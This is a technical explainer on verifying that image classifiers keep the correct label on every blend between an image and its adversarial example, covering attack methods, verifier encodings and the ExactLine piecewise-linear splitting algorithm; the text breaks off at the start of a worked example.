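# Verifying that a classifier keeps the correct label on every point between an image and its adversarial example

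## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Given a picture that such a network labels correctly, anyone with access to the network can usually compute a slightly altered copy that it labels wrongly. A person often cannot tell the two pictures apart. There are infinitely many blends between the picture and its altered copy, such as the one a tenth of the way across and the one halfway. Verifying the classifier on these blends means proving that it gives the correct label to every blend, or to every blend on a stated part of the way.

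In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) worked with photographs of bell peppers and altered copies that fool VGG19, a large image network. On the line between one photograph and its altered copy, they found a blend of the two that VGG19 labels as a strawberry. This blend lies about 98 percent of the way to the altered copy, or a little further.

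The original picture is the clean image, x, and the altered copy is the adversarial example, x'. The blends are the points x + α(x' − x) with α from 0 to 1, and together they form the segment. The number α is a blend's position. The clean image is at 0, the adversarial example is at 1, and at 0.5 every pixel is the average of its values in the two images. The segment property is the claim that the network's label is correct at every position in a stated interval. The interval matters because the claim is false at α = 1 if the adversarial example fools the network under test.

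Testing blends one at a time can disprove the property by finding a single wrong label, but it can't prove the property, because the label may change and change back between any two tested blends. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found an example of this in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They examined a line of inputs along which only the distance to the other plane varied. In one stretch, every sampled point gave the advice "weak left", but an exact computation over the whole line found a zone of "strong left" inside it. A denser sample would have caught that zone, but nobody knows beforehand how dense the sample must be. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged even 1.5 million simulated encounters insufficient to prove that a network for the same task has no faulty behaviour.

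### Images, scores and the margin

A network takes in an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, has 28 by 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers; a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number. A slightly altered copy of the image is a nearby point, and the segment is the straight line between the two. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) used this to make the search for errors finite. But the network can compute with any real number, and the segment property covers all real-valued blends of the two images, including those that an image file can't store.

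The last layer of the network produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this doesn't change which class ranks highest, so the analysis can leave it out, as Tran and colleagues do. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For example, with made-up numbers, if the correct class "bell pepper" scores 14.2, "strawberry" 11.7 and everything else less, the margin is 2.5. A positive margin means a correct label, so the segment property holds if the margin, which varies with α, stays positive along the whole segment.

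A person supplies the correct label, and no formula can check that choice. The property assumes that the clean image's label is also correct for every blend of that image and its adversarial example. Huang and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption for a whole region around an image. The assumption is hard to dispute when the alterations are too small to see.

### Adversarial examples and three ways of making them

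Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. With barely visible changes, they got AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, to label various unrelated pictures "ostrich". Their experiments on digits show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. It got none right after computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The line from an image to its adversarial example is therefore very unusual, and results on random lines tell us little about it.

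Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, but unreliably. Szegedy and colleagues built six small digit classifiers and tested each one on the examples made for the others. The error rates ranged from 2 percent to 87 percent, depending on the pair. An example is therefore adversarial for a particular network, and a different network may label it correctly.

Three methods of producing them recur in work on segments. The oldest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening that pixel increases the network's error J, and then moves all pixels by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

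x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

One step is often enough because small changes add up across many pixels. If a score depended linearly on 150,528 pixel values with weights of average size 0.01, shifting each value by 0.007 could move the score by more than 10.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient at each step and pulls the image back whenever it is further from x than the chosen limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM's single step tends to understate how vulnerable a network is. PGD's path may bend at every step, so the intermediate images generally do not lie on the straight segment between its two ends.

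DeepFool looks for a nearby boundary, where the label switches. At each step it replaces the network with a linear approximation, computes the closest point at which the approximation would change its label, and moves there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that this process often stops exactly on the boundary, so they lengthen the total change by 2 percent to cross it. When the process stops on the boundary, that point is 1/1.02, or about 0.98, of the way from the original image to the adversarial example. The method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest possible change, though the changes it finds are small.

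The length of the segment depends on the attack. On GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average length of the change relative to the length of the image, treating both as vectors. It was 0.19 percent for DeepFool and 4.7 percent for FGSM, with ε set just high enough for FGSM to fool the network on nine images in ten. That is a factor of about 25, so a statement about "the line to an adversarial example" can mean quite different things for the two attacks.

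### ReLU networks as functions made of affine parts

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The step before the fixed function is affine, meaning linear apart from the added constant. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a deep network as affine maps alternating with such fixed functions. In the networks discussed here, the fixed function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

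A ReLU computes max(0, z), which is affine in each of its two modes. As long as no neuron switches mode, the whole network is one affine function of the image. When a neuron switches, the network becomes a different affine function, and the two functions agree at the switch because max(0, z) has no jump at zero. Max-pooling layers, which the VGG networks use to keep the largest value in each small patch of the image, behave the same way. Along a segment, the plot of each score against α is therefore an unbroken line made of straight stretches. Each stretch covers one linear piece, and the position where two pieces meet is a breakpoint.

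An invented margin with three ReLUs shows what this implies for testing:

m(α) = 1 − 40·ReLU(α − 0.62) + 80·ReLU(α − 0.65) − 40·ReLU(α − 0.68)

The margin is 1 up to position 0.62, drops to −0.2 at 0.65, returns to 1 by 0.68 and stays there. The label is wrong between 0.645 and 0.655. Eleven tests at positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would all give a margin of 1. A hundred and one evenly spaced tests would hit the dip, but a dip a tenth as wide could fall between two of them. Continuity guarantees that some stretch around each correctly labelled blend is also correct, but it does not determine how long that stretch is.

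An affine function on an interval takes its lowest value at one of the ends, so in this example the values at the breakpoints 0, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 and 1 are enough to determine whether the label is correct at every position from 0 to 1. For a real network, the hard part is finding the breakpoints, which the algorithm of Sotoudeh and Thakur does.

### What a verifier decides

Checking the segment is a special case of a more general problem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem's usual form, which is to decide whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that answers with "true" or with a counterexample, an input from the set whose output violates the condition. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example that is about as simple as possible.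 The function returns its input unchanged, the inputs are all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the output should be at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample. If the condition were "at least 0.9", the answer would be "true". One line of algebra proves this, but no list of tested inputs could.

A sound verifier never declares a false property true. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true property and refutes every false one. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, and can also answer "unknown". They compute an interval that is guaranteed to contain all the outputs but may be too wide. If the margin actually ranges from 0.3 to 2 but the computed interval runs from −0.5 to 3, the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state. Attacks such as PGD have the opposite limitation, since they can refute a property by finding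 a counterexample but cannot prove that it holds.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that soundness proofs assume the network is computed in exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. Programming errors can also break a verifier whose theory is sound, so *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on problems designed to reveal such errors.

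### From the ball to the line

Most verification of image classifiers concerns all images within a given distance of a clean image, rather than the points between that image and an adversarial example. A classifier has ball robustness if it gives all the images within that distance the correct label. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at x if it gives the same label to every image in which no coordinate differs from x by more than δ. This is ball robustness when the label of x is correct. Because distance here is the largest change to any one coordinate, the "ball" is a box.

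Only one number, α, varies along the segment, whereas 784 numbers vary independently in the box around an MNIST digit, and as many as 150,528 can vary in the box around a colour photograph. If x' comes from FGSM with step size ε, and no pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, then x' is a corner of the box of radius ε, and the segment runs from the centre of the box to that corner. The box for a digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A proof for the whole box would also cover the segment, but a proof for the segment doesn't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere in the box. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as sitting in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

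Verifying the line is much easier than verifying a whole region around the image. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method rises steeply as the network grows. On their collision-avoidance networks, which had only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, proving robustness for one test point took six seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1.

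Work on ball robustness came first. In 2016 Huang and colleagues searched a region around an image by reducing it to finitely many points. Katz and colleagues objected that the result then depends on those points representing the region faithfully, and the method they published in 2017 rules out "irregularities hiding between the discrete points". Later work on balls mostly aimed at speed. Ren and colleagues name branch and bound, which keeps splitting a problem until quickly computed bounds settle each part, as the state of the art in 2026. In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur shrank the input set to a line, on which they could compute a network's behaviour exactly. Some of their lines ran from test images to FGSM copies. They used these mainly to count linear pieces, but they also suggested checking lines for counterexamples before starting a slow complete verifier. A year later Tran and colleagues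 verified VGG16 and VGG19 on very short stretches of segments that ended in DeepFool examples. That remains the closest published case to the segment property, though the stretches had to stop short of the endpoints because each endpoint fools the network.

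## How the property is stated and encoded

Write f_j(z) for the score that the network gives class j on an image z, and c for the correct class. The margin is then

m(z) = f_c(z) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(z)

and the segment property on the interval from a to b is the claim that

m(x + α(x' − x)) > 0 for every α with a ≤ α ≤ b.

With a = 0 and b = 1, the claim covers the whole segment, so it is false whenever x' fools the network under test. Running the network once on x' is enough to find this counterexample at α = 1, without a verifier. To get a property that might be true, one has to shorten the interval or pick a different endpoint.

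### Shortening the interval

A truncated segment starts at the clean image and stops at a position τ below 1. If the property holds up to 0.9, it also holds up to 0.5, so every segment has a single threshold below which the property is true and from which it is false. The threshold is the first position where the margin is no longer positive. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) pose the problem this way for changes such as hue and rotation, and look for the largest change up to which the margin stays positive. A complete verifier can find the threshold by binary search, because each answer about one τ rules out all the values on one side of it.

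A binary search that tests only single images, instead of using a verifier, can miss the first error. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, ran both kinds of search on lines from a clean image to a solid haze colour. For a picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the search by testing put the first error at position 0.365, where the network labelled the truck a bird. Marabou, a complete verifier, found an error at 0.0723, where the network labelled it a car. By 0.18 the label was "truck" again. A search that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.365 must have found a correct label at 0.25, and after that it never tests anything lower. The study used 30 images from each of two collections and reported no other disagreement, so the quick search is usually right, but its result doesn't show when it is wrong.

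A window runs from l to l + δ and need not contain the clean image. Tran and colleagues used windows on DeepFool segments, with l between 0.5 and 0.99 and δ at most 0.0000002, and proved the property on many of them. A true answer for a window applies only to that window. Covering the segment from the clean image to position 0.95 would take 4.75 million windows of the maximum width. Windows make sense when a particular position is already suspect, such as one just before the label changes, or when the network is too large to verify a longer interval.

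### Choosing another endpoint

It is reasonable to check the whole segment when x' fools some other network. Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues showed that adversarial examples transfer unreliably between networks, so network B usually gives the correct label to many examples that fool network A. For B, the property may be true or false on the full interval from 0 to 1, and checking only the endpoints can't determine which.

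The other network can also be an earlier version of the same one. Engineers might retrain a classifier after an attack and confirm that it now labels the old adversarial examples correctly. The segment property extends that check to every weaker version of the same alteration, because a label can be right at both ends of a line and wrong in the middle. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a way to compute one alteration P so that the images X + P, X + 2P and so on each get a class chosen in advance. In one example, the multiples from one to five got classes 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555, and the blends between them got those classes too. The chosen classes can be arbitrary, so in principle the correct class could be at the far end, with wrong ones before it. However, the alteration in that example was large and the image had only 32 by 32 pixels, so faint alterations may not allow the same control.

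A failed attack also supplies an endpoint. If PGD runs for its full number of steps and the network still labels the final image correctly, that image can serve as x'. Strictly speaking, it is an adversarial example only if some other network mislabels it. PGD's path rarely follows the straight line between the original image and x', so the attack has usually tested almost none of the blends. Whether the segment property holds on the full interval therefore remains an open question.

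Finally, the endpoint need not come from an attack. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) takes a handwritten digit and a copy corrupted by artificial fog, and requires the correct label on the whole line between them. Each point on the line shows the digit in a different amount of fog. The original network labelled 96.5 percent of ordinary digits correctly but only 20 percent of the foggy ones, so on most such lines the property is false for that network at the foggy endpoint, α = 1. The paper's repair method is designed to change the network so that the property holds.

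With natural corruptions, the endpoint may have no correct label. A foggy digit still has one, but the haze lines in *DeepCert* end in an image of one solid colour. On German speed-limit signs, Paterson and colleagues found that one class seemed almost immune to haze because their two best networks assigned the solid colour to that class. The property can therefore hold by accident all the way to α = 1 for signs of this class, while for other signs it is false at α = 1 through no fault of the network. These lines also need to be truncated, at a position where a person could still read the sign.

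### How the attack decides where the label changes

The attack sets the segment's direction and length, which together determine what a given τ means. The easiest case is FGSM, which computes the direction from the clean image alone and lets the user pick the step size ε. A larger ε gives a longer segment along the same ray, as long as no pixel hits the limit of its range. Suppose the first wrong label on that ray appears at a step size of 0.01. The crossing is then at position 0.5 on the segment for ε = 0.02, and at position 0.1 on the segment for ε = 0.1. "Verified up to 0.4" would be true of the first segment and false of the second, although the network and the ray are the same.

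DeepFool leaves the user less choice of τ, because its 2 percent overshoot tends to put the change of label at about 0.98 of the way from x to x'. The claim has a good chance of being true if the segment is truncated at 0.95, but is probably false if it is truncated at 0.99. DeepFool segments are also much shorter than FGSM segments, so a report of a verified interval should give the distance between x and x' along with τ.

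Some attacks choose an endpoint where the label changes. The attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) begins with a binary search on the segment between the image under attack and an image from the training set. The search stops at a point where the network gives two classes the same probability, within a small tolerance. If that point serves as x', the label changes at α ≈ 1 by construction. The main question is then whether the label also changes earlier on the segment, which a binary search can easily miss, as it did with the truck.

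### Giving the verifier one number as input

Many verifiers take a network and a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. A segment in pixel space is not a box unless the two images differ in a single pixel. The usual solution is to place one more layer in front of the network. This layer has one input, α, and computes

L(α) = x + α(x' − x).

The weights of L are the pixel differences x' − x, and its constants are the pixels of x. An MNIST digit gives 784 of each. The combined network f(L(α)) takes only α as input, and a one-dimensional box is an interval, so the limits a ≤ α ≤ b describe the wanted positions exactly. The score differences f_c − f_j are linear in the scores, and verifiers accept conditions on them directly. When the property is false, the verifier returns a position α where it fails, and anyone can check this by rebuilding the blend at α and running the original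 network on it.

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applied this construction to a network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from the air. The added layer adds s times a fire pattern to a background image, with s from 1 to 2, so the inputs form a straight line from an image with a fire to the same image with the fire signal twice as strong. The property was that the detector's confidence never falls below its value at s = 1. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, settled all 2,011 of these problems, each in under five minutes on one processor. The property held in 1,134 cases. In the other 877 (44%), some increase in the fire signal made the detector less confident than at s = 1.

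The same detector was much harder to check when the input had four numbers: the two coordinates of the fire, its intensity and the amount of blur. Refaeli and colleagues got 548 proofs and 212 counterexamples, while 1,251 problems timed out after four hours on a graphics processor. The three extra numbers are probably a large part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the blur problems also put a second neural network in front of the detector, which adds more neurons.

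The alternative to an extra layer is to leave the network alone and tie the pixels together with linear constraints. Every pixel z_i becomes a variable, α becomes one more, and the constraints are

z_i = x_i + α(x'_i − x_i) for every pixel i, and a ≤ α ≤ b.

These are linear because x and x' are fixed. Paterson and colleagues wrote their haze lines this way and extended Marabou to accept them. They add constraints for the network and for the negation of the property, which is that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. Marabou then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. If there are none, every blend gets the correct label and the property is true. Tran and colleagues put the constraints into an ImageStar, which describes a set of images by one fixed image, further images added to it in variable amounts, and linear limits on those amounts. For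 a segment, the fixed image is x, the only further image is x' − x, and the limits are those on α.

Both encodings describe the same blends, so the choice depends on the verifier. The extra layer works with any verifier that handles ordinary layers, but each pair of images needs its own modified network. Constraints allow the same network to be used for every pair if the verifier accepts conditions linking its inputs.

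### Why the smallest box around the segment is a poor substitute

The smallest box that contains the segment lets each pixel vary independently between its value in x and its value in x'. Every box verifier accepts this box, and a proof for it would also prove the segment property, with no need to encode the segment itself. But the box contains far more than the segment, and the property can easily be false in the rest of it.

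Take an image with two pixels and a network whose margin is

m(x1, x2) = 1 − 4|x1 − x2|.

On the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two pixels are always equal, so the margin is 1 everywhere and the property holds. The smallest box containing the segment is the unit square, and the margin at its corner (1, 0) is 1 − 4 = −3. A complete verifier given the square will correctly report a counterexample, but that counterexample isn't a blend of the two images, so it doesn't show that the property fails on the segment. The mismatch between box and segment is far greater for real images, which have hundreds of pixels or more.

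The example also shows how the extra layer can fail to help. This margin can be built with two ReLUs, since |x1 − x2| = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). A verifier that uses plain interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. From α between 0 and 1, it computes that x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1 but does not record that they are equal, so it is back to checking the whole square. Each ReLU could then be as high as 1, and the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4 − 4 = −7, which is below the true minimum over the square.

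There are two ways to avoid this. One is to multiply the extra layer into the network's first layer before verification starts, which is possible because both are affine. In the example, x1 − x2 becomes α − α = 0, and the bound is exactly 1. The other is to use a verifier that keeps each quantity as a linear expression in α instead of just a range. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) describes the same trade-off in a program that can replace a segment with its bounding box at any layer. If the program does this at the start, the analysis is fast but often fails to prove true properties.

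Experiments on related properties show how much a box can reduce the range that is certified. Mohapatra and colleagues varied the lightness of CIFAR-10 images, which moves each image along a path of straight segments. For a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, they certified lightness changes of 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they used a box with a separate range for each pixel. Adding layers in front of the network to turn the lightness change into pixels raised the average to 0.047, and also splitting the lightness range into smaller parts raised it to 0.244. A grid search found the first errors at 0.263 on average, so the refined method left little of that distance undecided, whereas the box certified less than half a percent of it.

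Splitting can also make a proof with boxes possible where a single box fails. If we cut the diagonal in the two-pixel example into N equal parts and draw a box around each, the pixels in any one box differ by at most 1/N. The margin is then at least 1 − 4/N, which is positive for N = 5, so five boxes are enough. Real networks can need many more. For rotations, which move the pixels along strongly curved paths, Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that plain splitting would take about 40,000 parts.

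### Ties and legal pixel values

The definition requires a margin above zero, so a tie between the correct class and another class counts as a failure. Ren and colleagues use the same strict condition in their general statement of the verification problem. The haze constraints in *DeepCert* have the same effect, because a solution in which a wrong class ties with the correct one refutes the property. Counting ties as failures is the cautious choice because the label in a tie depends on how the software breaks it, for instance by choosing the class listed first.

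A tie always occurs at the edge of the region where the property holds, because the margin is continuous and must pass through zero to become negative. The property fails at this threshold position, where the margin is zero, so there is no largest τ for which it holds.

Some tools, such as the repair method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, accept only conditions with "at least" or "at most". For these tools, it is enough to require a margin of at least some small positive number γ. Some γ always works when the strict property is true, because a continuous function that is positive on a closed interval has a positive minimum there. The wildfire property needs "at least" for a different reason. At s = 1 the detector's confidence equals the value it is compared with, so a strict inequality would always be false, just as the property on the full segment is false whenever x' fools the network.

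Each pixel of a blend is a weighted average of its values in x and x', so it lies between them. If both images are within the legal range of 0 to 1, every blend is too, and the encoding needs no extra condition to exclude impossible images. (Storing a blend in an image file rounds its pixels, which usually moves it slightly off the line.) An attack program that doesn't clip pixel values to this range can return an x' outside it, and then part of the segment is also outside.

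### Other families with one parameter, and the lack of a benchmark

Haze fits the segment form exactly, with a solid colour as the endpoint. It also allows a direct comparison between lines and balls. For one speed-limit sign, Paterson and colleagues found that the smallest box containing an error had radius 0.002 for one network and 0.006 for another. The second network was three times as robust by that measure, but it withstood haze only up to position 0.525, while the first withstood it up to 0.623. For another sign the two radii were equal, but one network tolerated twice as much haze as the other. The ball's radius doesn't show how a network behaves along one direction, so a line that matters in practice needs its own check.

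Contrast is less convenient to encode. In *DeepCert*, a contrast change of strength ε turns a pixel value v into (v − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) and then clips the result to [0, 1]. Because ε also appears in the denominator, the image is not an affine function of ε. The study tested contrast and blur but verified only haze. Mohapatra and colleagues use a different formula, (1 + ε_c)v + ε_b, where ε_c controls contrast and ε_b controls brightness. This formula is affine in both parameters before clipping, and two ReLUs reproduce the clipping exactly, since clip(u, 0, 1) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1).

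Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, expressed blur as a line segment between two images. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using a small grid of weights called the kernel. They let the kernel change gradually from one that leaves the image unchanged to one that blurs it fully. For a diagonal camera shake over three pixels, the weight of the central pixel falls as 1 − 2z/3 while the weights of its two diagonal neighbours rise as z/3, with z going from 0 to 1. Since blurring is linear in the weights, the resulting images lie on the straight line from the clean image to its blurred copy, and z gives the position along it. An extra layer in front of the network computes the image from z.

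With small kernels and weak blur, they proved most of the properties they tried. An older method, which gives every pixel its own range, proved none on the same networks. But its boxes have to cover every kernel with weights between 0 and 1, which makes them larger than the smallest box around a single line, so the comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage.

Other families have one parameter but trace a curve through pixel space. Mirman and colleagues move in a straight line through the latent space of an image generator, and the resulting pictures show a head turning from one side to the other. The midpoint of the straight pixel segment between the first and last pictures is instead a meaningless overlay of two faces. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends verification to changes of camera viewpoint, where the camera has six degrees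 of freedom. For an adversarial example, the straight pixel segment is a more natural choice because x and x' look nearly the same, and so does every image between them.

There appears to be no shared benchmark of segments that end in adversarial examples. The closest is the set of 20 bell pepper photographs that Tran and colleagues attacked with DeepFool, along with its windows and two VGG networks, and their code is public. The technical obstacles to building a benchmark are small. Refaeli and colleagues stored each of their problems as a network file and a property file, in formats that other verifiers can also read, and a segment with its extra layer could be stored the same way. The benchmark would have to include the altered images as well as the name of the attack, because PGD often starts from a random point and a second run may end in a different x'. For now, studies use different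 networks, endpoints and intervals, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods.

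## Splitting the segment into linear pieces

ExactLine, the algorithm that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019, finds the breakpoints of a network along a segment. It takes a network and the two ends of a line, and returns a list of positions

0 = α₀ < α₁ < … < αₙ = 1

such that every output of the network is affine between any two neighbours on the list.

The algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time, keeping a list of positions on the segment. For each position, it stores α and the current layer's output at that point. The list starts with two entries, α = 0 with the pixels of the clean image and α = 1 with the pixels of the adversarial example. Affine layers only change the stored outputs, while ReLU and max-pooling layers can also add positions.

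### Affine layers and the first ReLU layer

An affine layer A turns a straight line into a straight line and keeps proportions along it:

A(x + α(x' − x)) = A(x) + α(A(x') − A(x)).

An affine layer A maps the point a third of the way from x to x' to the point a third of the way from A(x) to A(x'), and the same holds for any other fraction. The segment stays straight, so the layer adds no breakpoints and the algorithm only has to apply it to the two ends. Fully connected layers and convolutions are affine, and so is batch normalisation in a trained network, where it just rescales each value and shifts it by a fixed amount.

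A ReLU layer applies max(0, z) to each value separately. Let Q be the list of values that enter the layer at α = 0, and R the list at α = 1. The value that enters neuron i is then Q_i + α(R_i − Q_i), and the neuron switches mode where this is zero, at

α = −Q_i/(R_i − Q_i).

If Q_i and R_i differ but have the same sign, the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. The neuron switches on the infinite line through x and x' but outside the segment, so the algorithm discards the result. If Q_i and R_i are equal, the neuron's input is constant and there is no breakpoint to find. Each neuron in the first ReLU layer adds at most one breakpoint, because its input changes linearly along the segment and can cross zero only once. No neuron switches between neighbouring breakpoints, so the layer is affine there.

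Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that judges loan applications from age and income (in thousands of dollars). Its two neurons compute

approval score = ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3)
extra premium = ReLU(2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3).

A 20-year-old applicant earns $30,000 and expects steady raises to $50,000 at age 30. The inputs of the two ReLUs are −1 and 4 at age 20, and 2 and −2 at age 30. The first neuron switches on 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3 of the way through the ten years, at about age 23.3, and the second switches off −4/(−2 − 4) = 2/3 of the way through, at about age 26.7. The approval score is zero until age 23.3, and the extra premium is zero from age 26.7 on. Three affine formulas, one for each piece, describe the network's output over the ten years.

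### Carrying each piece to the next layer

After the first ReLU layer, the segment has become a chain of straight pieces. The algorithm now treats each piece as a segment of its own. It applies the next affine layer to the two ends of the piece, uses the results as the new Q and R, and solves the same equation for every neuron of the next ReLU layer. A solution t between 0 and 1 says how far along the piece the neuron switches. If the piece runs from position α_k to position α_(k+1), the new breakpoint is at

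α_k + t(α_(k+1) − α_k),

because the earlier layers are affine on this piece and so keep proportions along it.

The proof that this works for the whole network applies the same argument to each layer. The earlier layers act as one affine function on the old piece, and the next layer is affine on each of the smaller pieces. Their composition is therefore affine on each smaller piece. If the earlier layers produce the same values at both ends of a piece, they produce those values all along it. The formula for t would then divide by zero, but no neuron can switch there, so the method leaves the piece unsplit.

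A neuron in a later layer can add several breakpoints because its input is no longer a single straight line. Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four pieces in a layer with two values. At the chain's five corners, the first value is 1, −1, −1, 1 and 3.5. It crosses zero halfway along the first and third pieces, so the ReLU layer cuts each of them in half, giving six pieces. The number of pieces can therefore multiply from layer to layer, though in practice it stays far below the worst case.

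ReLU networks need this repeated splitting, but some other networks don't. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies networks whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their input. Goyal and Dutta cover a rectangle of the image with one uniform shade and vary the shade, which also moves the image along a straight line in pixel space. All breakpoints come from the first hidden layer. Between breakpoints, that layer's outputs are constant, so the inputs to later neurons are constant too and those neurons cannot switch. For a given position of the rectangle, testing one shade from each interval is therefore enough. In a ReLU network, the values keep changing between the first layer's breakpoints, so later neurons can switch anywhere along a piece.

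The method also works for other activation functions made of straight parts. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers any such function with K bends. On each piece, a neuron's input is affine and reaches each bend at most once, so the neuron adds at most K breakpoints to that piece. The leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, has one bend, like the ordinary ReLU. Smooth functions such as tanh have no straight parts, so ExactLine cannot split them exactly.

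### Max-pooling layers

A max-pooling layer is affine as long as the same entry stays largest in each of its windows, the small patches from which it keeps the maximum. Suppose entry m is the largest at the start of a piece. Entry i catches up with it at

α = (Q_i − Q_m) / ((R_m − Q_m) − (R_i − Q_i)).

The algorithm computes where each of the other entries in the window would overtake m and takes the earliest such position ahead as the next breakpoint. The entry that overtakes m there becomes the new m. The search continues from that breakpoint until m is the largest entry at the far end.

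For example, a window might have three values, where the first falls from 3 to 1 along the segment, the second stays at 2, and the third rises from 0 to 3. The first is largest at the start. It equals the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.6, so the first breakpoint is at 0.5. The second is then largest until 2/3, after which the third exceeds it and stays largest to the end. The point at 0.6 isn't a breakpoint because the first and third values are both below 2 there.

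Many image networks place a max-pooling layer directly before or after a ReLU layer. If every value in a pooling window is negative, the two layers together output zero regardless of which value is largest. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore handle the two layers in one step and leave out the breakpoints that don't affect the output.

### Why checking the ends of the pieces is enough

The remaining step is to use the pieces to check the label. Let d_j be the score of the correct class minus the score of another class j. Szász and colleagues compute these differences by adding one more affine layer at the end of the network. Affine layers add no breakpoints, so each difference is affine on every linear piece.

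Consider a piece from position p to position q. Every position on it has the form p + t(q − p) with t from 0 to 1, and

d_j(p + t(q − p)) = (1 − t) · d_j(p) + t · d_j(q).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the values at the two ends, so it is positive when both values are. If the label is correct at both ends of the piece, both values are positive for every other class j, so the correct class scores higher than all the others along the whole piece. If the label is wrong or tied at either end, that end is a counterexample.

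The segment property therefore holds on the interval from a to b exactly when the margin is positive at a, at b and at every breakpoint between them. This is true even when a and b lie inside pieces, as they usually will, because part of a linear piece is also linear. ExactLine can list a position where a neuron switches but no output bends. Checking the margin there takes a little time but doesn't change the result.

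*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives a more general form of the rule, which holds for any condition that describes a convex set of outputs. This means that if two outputs satisfy the condition, so does every point on the straight line between them. The condition that one particular class scores highest is convex, but the condition that the label is one of two acceptable classes is not. Suppose that along one piece the score of "car" falls from 2 to 0, the score of "truck" rises from 0 to 2, and "bird" stays at 1.2. The label is "car" at one end and "truck" at the other, but "bird" in the middle, where "car" and "truck" both score 1. If either vehicle were acceptable, checking only the two ends would miss this error. The segment property avoids the problem because it requires the same class throughout.

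The same differences give the crossings. If d_j has opposite signs at p and q, it is zero at

p + (q − p) · d_j(p) / (d_j(p) − d_j(q)).

With only two classes, this is a crossing. With more classes, one has to solve the equation for each rival and keep the positions where all the differences are positive, because the closest rival can change in the middle of a piece. These positions form a single interval, so a piece contains at most two crossings, and the label is correct on the whole piece if it is correct at both ends. The label can also be correct in the middle of a piece when it is wrong at both ends. For example, if one difference rises from −1 to 3 along a piece while another falls from 3 to −1, the label is correct between one quarter and three quarters of the way along.

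The crossings give every stretch of the segment on which the label is correct. They therefore determine whether the property holds for any choice of a and b, and how far a truncated segment can extend before the label becomes incorrect. A verifier that returns only yes or no would need a separate run for each interval.

### A worked example

Take images with two pixels, x1 and x2, and let s = x1 + x2. The clean image is x = (0, 0) and the adversarial example is x' = (1, 1). The network has two classes. The wrong class always scores 0, so the score of the correct class is also the margin:

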